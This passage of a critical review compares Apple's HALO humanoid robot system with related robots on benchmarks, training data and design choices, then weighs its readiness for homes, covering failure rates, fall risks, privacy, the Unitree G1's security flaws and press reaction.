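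| TANGO, real environments | 3 | Three scenes in each of three settings, so up to nine |
| TANGO, tasks with several steps | No | Single instructions with several turns and an obstacle |
| GRAIL, training environments | 2 | Two room templates and 1,000 generated terrains |

All five errors make HALO look better by comparison. The mistake in VLK's trial count is easy to make, because Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about the number. The entries for tasks with several steps are more debatable. Apple's table has a symbol for partial abilities, which would have fitted both VLK and TANGO. A full tick for VLK would be too generous, because it has no counterpart to HALO's orchestrator and Wang and colleagues give no success rate for their chains.

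The number of environments matters most, because HALO's main claim is about unfamiliar rooms. If TANGO's nine scenes are all different places, Li and colleagues tested their robot in more unfamiliar places than Apple did, though with only five trials in each.

The table also puts all "object interaction" in one row, so HALO gets the same tick for pushing boxes and sitting on chairs as GRAIL gets for picking up a peach. A separate row for grasping would have shown HALO's largest gap.

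### Why the success rates can't be ranked

HALO's 91% is the highest average in the results above, but it doesn't show that HALO is the best system, because the averages depend heavily on which tasks each team chose. For example, VLK's average rises from 83% to 94% without the two tasks that involve raised surfaces.

The rooms and the success criteria also differ. VLK worked in places that its designers had scanned, which should make its tasks easier. TANGO had to follow directions for up to 30 metres and FetchMan has to lift the bowl, while HALO succeeds at walking to an object if it stops within a metre of it.

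Sitting down is the closest thing to a shared test. ZeroWBC's robot sat on a sofa in 42 of 50 trials (95% interval 71 to 92%) and on a chair in 38 of 50 (63 to 86%), although its designers had removed all chairs from the training data. HALO's robot sat down in 51 of 60 trials (74 to 92%). These intervals, calculated with the Wilson formula, overlap, so the trials don't show a clear difference.

This is surprising, because ZeroWBC's tracker has no depth camera and the system can't replan. Planning everything in advance may even help with sitting. ZeroWBC plans the whole movement from an image taken at the start, before the robot turns its back to the seat, while HALO keeps making new plans after it can no longer see the seat. But ZeroWBC can't respond if someone moves the chair. When its designers tried replanning during the movement, a delay of about 400 milliseconds made the robot lag and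 jitter.

A fair comparison would run several systems on the same tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation in *HUGE*, using HumanoidArena, a benchmark of seven tasks that include opening a door, sitting on a sofa and navigating by sight. Apple could have tested HALO on the tasks that overlap with its skills, but would have had to adapt it to the benchmark's scenes.

Apple also didn't run any other system in its six real environments. Li and colleagues, by contrast, tested an existing navigation model with Unitree's standard walking controller in the same scenes as TANGO. It succeeded in 23 of 45 trials, compared with 30 for TANGO. Apple may have had few candidates, since few open-source systems for humanoid interaction support whole-body control, according to ZeroWBC. Still, even a simple baseline would have given readers some idea of how hard the environments were.

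### Is HALO's combination new?

Hu and colleagues claim that no earlier system combines a tracker that senses its surroundings with whole-body plans from a generative model running entirely on the robot. Each part had existed separately. *Deep Whole-body Parkour* and Perceptive BFM have trackers that sense the terrain, but somebody has to supply the movement. VLK, TANGO and ZeroWBC generate whole-body plans, but their trackers don't sense their surroundings and their planning models run on computers off the robot.

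GRAIL comes closest to HALO. In simulation, its tracker receives a height map of the surroundings while following movements taken from generated videos. For the physical robot, a network running on a desktop computer instead turns the head camera's colour image into compressed commands for a body controller, without making an explicit plan.

The claim therefore holds against all of these systems, although an earlier example may exist outside this handful of papers. It is also narrow, because it depends on the system generating its plans on the robot. Without that requirement, a team could have met the description by adding a depth camera to VLK's tracker.

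HALO's two new elements, depth images and running everything on the robot, have measurable but moderate effects. Without the depth images, HALO scored 10 points lower at sitting in simulation. Running everything on the robot removes the need for a network connection but makes planning slower. VLK takes 31 milliseconds per plan on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card, while HALO takes about 155 on its Mac mini. Planning on an external computer isn't always faster, though. TANGO uses a larger model on a server and makes only two plans a second, while HALO makes three.

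Apple's table caption also describes HALO as unique in chaining skills while it operates. That may be true of the systems in the table, but HomeBody, the Stanford and Caltech project from two months earlier, already had an AI agent that selected and sequenced a humanoid's skills.

### Results that bear on HALO's design

The other teams' experiments are more useful for judging HALO's design than for ranking HALO against other robots, because some of them test design choices that Apple made without a controlled experiment.

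The TANGO team's results support Apple's finding that smooth joins between plans are important. TANGO joins its plans with the same training-time method as HALO, though the two systems have different tasks and networks. Without that method, TANGO's success rate in cluttered virtual scenes fell from 44% to 11%, and HALO's success rate at sitting fell from 84% to 24%.

The case for HALO's frozen image encoder looks weaker. Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of robot controller on HumanoidArena, all built on Qwen models like HALO's. With the pretrained model frozen, the controllers averaged 0%, 24% and 30% across the seven tasks. Training the whole model raised the averages to 55%, 58% and 60%. Apple's engineers also noticed an improvement, informally, when they fine-tuned HALO's encoder. But HALO does far better with a frozen encoder than Liu and colleagues' controllers did, so training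 the encoder may not improve HALO by as much.

FetchMan's encoder is also frozen, but Rayyan and colleagues chose DINOv3, an image model that captures geometry well. When they replaced it with SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, success on the real robot fell from 17 of 30 trials to 0 of 10. Instead of training its encoder, Apple could add one like DINOv3 alongside Qwen, which might give the motion generator more precise positions without losing Qwen's general knowledge.

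HALO's tracker also receives no information about the purpose of a plan. VLK partly solves this problem by having its planner predict, for each planned pose, whether each wrist should be touching the box. The tracker uses these contact labels to keep hold of the box. The robot picked up a box from the floor in 34 of 40 trials with the labels and in none of 10 without them. Similar labels might help HALO keep both hands on a box while pushing.

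HALO's tracker can also drift from the planned path without detecting it. ZeroWBC's tracker puts more weight on the path of the pelvis, hands and feet through the room than on exact joint angles. This raised success at sitting on a sofa from 48% with SONIC, NVIDIA's general-purpose tracker, to 84%, and at moving a box from 16% to 64%. HALO may therefore gain more from reducing drift than from generating better plans.

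Apple never varied the amount of movement data, but VLK also offers some evidence that it matters. With a tenth of its training data, VLK was good at walking to objects in simulation but never picked a box up from a raised surface. With all the data, it succeeded in 46% of those attempts. More movement data may help HALO with contact-heavy skills too, even though increasing the number of rooms from 100 to 1,000 hardly improved its sitting.

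### Robots that handle objects

HALO can't pick anything up, but some robots trained on human demonstrations can, even in unfamiliar homes. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that let wheeled robots with two arms tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The data included about 400 hours of household tasks that people had recorded with such robots in about 100 homes. At the Chinese market price for teleoperation, 400 hours would cost roughly $28,000 to $56,000, though recording in 100 private homes probably costs more.

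Teleoperation in many real homes is therefore possible, at least with robots that can't fall over. A humanoid is harder to operate. For ZeroWBC, two people spent eight hours teleoperating a G1 to record about 100 successful examples of moving a box, each about 15 seconds long. That is 16 person-hours for about 25 minutes of data, or about 38 person-hours per hour of data. Failed grasps, dropped boxes and lost balance took up much of the time.

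Even so, such data are becoming easier to get. Liu and colleagues trained their HuGE models on about 1,350 hours of recordings of people, 322 hours of simulated robots and 418 hours of real humanoid demonstrations. The real humanoid demonstrations alone are larger than HALO's whole training set, and 378 hours of them come from one dataset that BitRobot, Unitree and Hugging Face published in 2026. This weakens Hu and colleagues' argument that no large enough collection exists, although nobody knows how much data would be enough.

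On a real G1 with dexterous hands, one HuGE model had to pick up a bottle of cola from a table, walk to a bin, crouch and put the bottle inside. After training on 110 robot demonstrations, it succeeded in 13 of 30 trials. Adding 400 demonstrations by people raised this to 18, and replacing the human arms in those videos with rendered robot arms raised it to 20. The difference between 13 and 20 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Five of the ten failures with the rendered arms happened while picking up the bottle, partly because the heavy hands made the robot unstable.

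In the cola test, the robot combines walking, grasping and crouching in a way that HALO can't. But the test is weak evidence of how the robot would do in new rooms, because Liu and colleagues varied the position of the bottle on the table, not the surroundings. HALO's simpler skills were tested in more varied places.

GRAIL and FetchMan learned grasping from synthetic data, without teleoperation. HALO's lack of grasping is therefore a limit of its own pipeline, not of simulation in general.

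*ATLAS* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as HALO, describes another approach. Its G1 robot starts from a written prompt and one video of a person doing a task. An AI agent divides the movement into steps and specifies what to grasp and how to recognize success. Software then shifts the recorded reach so that the hand arrives at the object in front of the robot, and a fixed tracker follows the adjusted movement. Using one video of a person picking up a cup, the robot picked up a mango, a paper ball and a bottle in three different scenes.

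ATLAS also improves as it works. After each attempt, a small model learns how the hand's actual position differs from the commanded one, and another network uses that model to correct later reaches. With these corrections, success at picking up three objects from the floor rose from 25% to 63%. The robots in this comparison were calibrated differently, so the corrections may not explain the whole increase.

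When ATLAS misses a grasp, it tries again from the same place, using information from the miss. HALO's orchestrator can also retry a step, but its motion generator does not learn from the failure. However, ATLAS needs an external computer to recognize objects and update its models, while HALO can work without one.

With ATLAS, a new skill takes only one short video and a written prompt. If that works for a wide range of household tasks, it would avoid most of the design work that each new HALO skill requires.

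### What each kind of data buys

For a robot that will stay in one home, scanning the rooms may be the best choice. VLK reached the right object almost every time, even though the researchers kept moving the furniture. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that a short video scan costs a fifteenth as much as teleoperation. But somebody has to scan each new home, and in VLK's case also mark every relevant object by hand.

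Generated rooms avoid those visits, so one training run can serve many homes. Generating the data doesn't have to take much compute. Rayyan and colleagues produced about 650 hours of data in roughly 40 GPU-hours, about as much compute as Apple used for one hour of data. They used ready-made scenes and a scripted robot, and an existing controller handled the legs, so their examples contain much less detail about whole-body movement than HALO's. Even so, the gap suggests that Apple could greatly reduce the compute its pipeline needs.

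Recordings of people are most useful for supplying new movements, which generated rooms don't provide. One person wearing a camera and motion-capture equipment recorded about 300 examples of ZeroWBC's box task in two hours, or about 24 seconds per example, compared with almost 10 minutes for teleoperation. Generating videos also saves the actor's time, but GRAIL needs about 14 minutes of processing for every five seconds of movement, or about 168 hours for an hour of data.

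People's bodies differ from robots', and videos of people don't record forces. ZeroWBC's robot often lifted the box and then dropped it while carrying it, because its hands had too little grip and no sense of touch. Teleoperation records data from the robot's own hands and cameras, so it is still valuable for delicate handling despite its cost. HuGE's results suggest that adding recordings of people can make a modest number of robot demonstrations more useful.

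Apple could combine these sources without replacing its pipeline. It could add recordings of people picking things up, just as it added motion capture for box-pushing, once it has a robot hand and a tracker that can carry out the pickup motions.

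## How far HALO is from a robot for the home

Apple's newest product for the home, HomeView, is a 7-inch display that can't move by itself. Apple introduced it on 13 October 2026 for video calls, music and controlling household devices. Voorhees (2026) reported in *Apple Unveils HomeView* that it costs $299 and would launch on 13 November. That date is nine days after the HALO paper.

Apple is reportedly also working on a version that moves. The Information's *Inside Apple’s Slog to Create Its First Robot* describes a nine-inch screen that swivels on an arm and resembles the Pixar lamp. MacDailyNews' *Apple preps 9-inch HomeView Ultra with 360-degree robotic arm* (2026), which summarizes that report, gives a price of about $1,000 and a target of 2027 that could slip to 2028. The arm would turn the screen toward whoever is speaking, and the device might try to shoo a cat off a table. The name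 is uncertain, according to MacRumors' *Apple 'HomeView Ultra' With 9-Inch 360º Screen Detailed in New Report* (2026).

The project has been slow. MacDailyNews dates its start to around 2019, while 周 says Tim Cook, then the chief executive, pushed it forward in 2022. Apple mostly settled the hardware about two years ago, but its teams have disagreed about what the software should do. Software also held up the ordinary HomeView. *Apple's HomeViews Reportedly Collected Dust in Warehouses* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the displays sat in storage for most of a year because of delays to Siri. John Ternus, the new chief executive, wants Apple to get serious about robots, but The Information calls the company's progress on its first robot "plodding".

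Apple has also explored a wheeled robot that follows people around, an indoor drone and a laundry-folding machine, none with a confirmed release plan. The rumour closest to HALO comes from the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who thinks Apple may be working on a humanoid for 2028, according to TechCentral.ie.

None of these reports connects HALO to a product. That alone is weak evidence, because The Information's article came out two days before the HALO paper, but the paper doesn't mention a product either. 周 imagines a household where Siri handles conversation, HomeView coordinates and a humanoid does the physical work, but offers this as a guess about Apple's direction.

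### About two failures a day

If a household made 20 requests a day, each for one of HALO's six skills, a robot with a 91% success rate would fail 1.8 times a day on average, or more than 600 times a year. It would get through a whole day without a failure about once a week.

| Requests | Success rate | Failures per 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills, average in the real trials | 91% | 1.8 |
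| Single skills, low end if trials in the same place are correlated | 84% | 3.2 |
| Chained tasks, average in the real trials | 70% | 6 |
| Rate needed for one failure a week | 99.3% | 0.14 |

The figure for chained tasks comes from only 30 trials in one place. It may still be the more relevant one, since most household jobs take more than one skill.

Repeating a request would help with occasional errors. If the attempts were independent, two in a row would fail only about once every six days. But if an awkward armchair caused the first failure, the second attempt would probably fail too.

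A robot would have to succeed about 420 times in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails no more than once a week. That is more than all of HALO's real single-skill trials combined.

Most of HALO's six skills also aren't chores. Sitting down and crawling under a table are useful ways of moving, but pushing a box is the only skill that does any work for the robot's owner.

Alper Canberk, a researcher at Sunday Robotics, describes a more typical household job in an interview with the Florida television station WFTV. A robot has to take a plate from the dining table, find the dishwasher and put the plate in correctly. HALO lacks the hands for this, and it cannot search for the dishwasher or remember where it was. Canberk argues that robots need a lasting representation of the home, and says Sunday Robotics taught its robot to use one with 3D scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000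 hours of navigation data. Canberk has a commercial interest in that approach, but HALO's failures after crouching, when the next target was out of view, support the argument that robots need memory.

### Falls, pets and stairs

Apple hasn't published how many of HALO's failures were falls, which matter most in a home with small children or pets.

If the 37.56 kg robot falls and its center of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases about 260 joules, roughly as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 2.6 metres. The robot would spread the impact over a larger area than the weight would, but it could still badly hurt a small child or a cat.

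Even if none of the 31 failures had been a fall, 360 trials would be too few to show that the robot is safe. If the trials were independent, the true fall rate could still be as high as about 0.8% per request, or about one fall every six days at 20 requests a day.

Pets and children also create situations that HALO's training doesn't cover. The tracker's training included sudden pushes that changed the robot's speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. A 20 kg dog running at 2 metres per second would change the robot's speed by about 0.53 metres per second if the dog passed on half its momentum. The robot might stay upright, but its training doesn't ensure that.

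Sitting is a particular worry because the robot lowers itself backward with its cameras facing away from the seat. If a cat jumps onto the chair after the robot has turned around, HALO has no direct way to detect it. The tracker could respond only once the robot's weight was on the cat.

A child walking into the robot's path is easier to see but still hard to avoid. New motion plans take 0.5 to 0.83 seconds to reflect a change in the scene, and a child walking at 1 metre per second covers 50 to 83 cm in that time. The tracker reacts faster, but Hu and colleagues report that it learned to use its depth camera in a scene with flat ground, furniture and movable objects, and they don't mention people.

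Neither HALO's training rooms nor its subtasks include stairs. When following a person, the orchestrator is supposed to continue while the person is visible, and only the operator can end the task. The published prompt has no rule for stopping at the top of a staircase if that person walks down it, and no rules about children or pets. Such rules would be easy to add, but a check that takes more than a second is too slow to be the main protection against a fall.

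### Why an emergency stop isn't enough

A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so a stop button that cuts their power can make it fall and cause an accident. Cutting the power is safer for many other machines, such as a vacuum robot, which stops moving, or an industrial arm, which brakes can hold in place. A legged robot for the home would need a controlled way to stop, such as lowering itself to the floor away from people. HALO's orchestrator can order the robot to stand or hold its pose, but both depend on a working tracker.

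Safety standards have only begun to deal with this. ISO 13482, an international standard first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that help around the house, but it predates the sale of humanoids like the G1. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. That draft covered industrial robots, whose operators can train staff and fence off an area, precautions that parents can't take in a living room.

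Hu and colleagues don't report testing HALO against any safety standard. This is normal for a laboratory demonstration with engineers nearby, but a company selling the robot to families would have to do much more.

### Where the camera images go

HALO has a privacy advantage over robots that depend on a remote server because, by default, its camera images don't have to leave the robot.

The optional cloud mode loses that advantage. At one image every two seconds, the robot would send about 1,800 pictures of the home per hour of activity to the company that runs the larger model. These could include people, documents and screens, and a moving robot sees more of a home than a display on a shelf.

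A household could reduce the exposure by using the cloud model only to plan difficult requests and the local model to supervise each step. It would then send one image to the cloud instead of hundreds. Hu and colleagues don't describe this split, but their design seems to allow it.

HALO runs locally, but the paper doesn't say whether the system stores images on the robot. It also doesn't say whether engineers need a password to open the optional web page that shows the robot's state, its plan and the camera view. These details matter little in a research prototype, but buyers of a home robot would need to know them.

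### The security of the robot itself

HALO's privacy also depends on the G1, which has its own computer and factory software. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including the G1. An attacker within radio range could take full control of the robot's built-in computer, and an infected robot could attack others nearby. The Spanish company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 regularly sent data about its condition to servers in China without notifying its owner.

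At the end of that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release updates. A particular robot's security therefore depends on its software version and how its owner has connected it. Hu and colleagues don't mention either for Apple's G1.

Keeping HALO's own software offline wouldn't stop an attack over Bluetooth. Someone who controls a humanoid's computer may be able to steal photographs and, more seriously, move the robot or make it fall.

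In May 2025, members of the House committee on competition with China asked the government to consider restricting Unitree. That September, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which could lead to tariffs. Neither step banned the G1, but US policy on Chinese technology changes quickly, and later restrictions could affect a product built on this robot.

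### A Chinese robot with a Chinese model

Press reaction to HALO was divided. AppleInsider called the robot "staggeringly capable". Ten days after the paper came out, the columnist 周 called it a stitched-together monster and suggested that unkind critics might see a rebadged machine. The columnist argued that people had waited almost ten years for an Apple robot and got a Unitree G1 carrying a Mac mini that runs Alibaba's Qwen.

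The critics are right that HALO uses parts developed outside Apple, which also include KIMODO, Infinigen and Physical Intelligence's method for joining plans. Apple trained a decoder for the motion generator with about 49 million parameters, while the two Qwen models together have 37 billion.

Those numbers are a poor measure of Apple's contribution, though. Qwen can't make a G1 sit on a chair it recognizes. Apple's team built the pipeline that uses the borrowed tools to produce matching images, instructions and movements, and trained the networks that produce and follow the plans. How the parts are assembled also matters a lot, since HALO failed at most attempts to sit in controlled experiments when the team didn't join the plans together.

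Using another company's robot was also practical. Apple had to modify the hardware and low-level control software, so it needed a robot whose maker allows such changes. 周 points out that the American alternatives were hard to get. Tesla was keeping its Optimus robots mostly in its own factories, with outside deliveries not due until around the end of 2027. Boston Dynamics didn't sell its electric Atlas to the public, and Figure had tied its robot closely to its own AI model. Unitree, by contrast, gets more than 70% of its humanoid revenue from research and education.

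The G1 is also cheap for a humanoid, starting at 99,000 yuan, or about $14,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. Apple's version probably cost more, since it has 29 joints and the simplest G1 has 23. The starting price is reasonable for a laboratory, but even that is about 14 times the reported price of the screen on an arm and far too much for most households.

Qwen would be easier for Apple to replace than the G1. The orchestrator already accepts other models, so switching would mostly mean adjusting the prompt and testing again. A new encoder for the motion generator would require retraining the decoder, but the team could keep its rooms and movements. A robot with different proportions would need new movements, camera images, joint measurements and a new tracker. If Apple built its own humanoid, it could reuse the method but would have to repeat much of the work.

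The most serious complaint about HALO for home use is that it can't grasp anything. 周 calls handling objects one of the hardest problems for robots in the physical world, and HALO's trials don't test it. Other G1 systems trained without teleoperation can already pick things up, so using the G1 doesn't explain why HALO can't. For now, HALO could walk to a dropped toy but couldn't pick it up.
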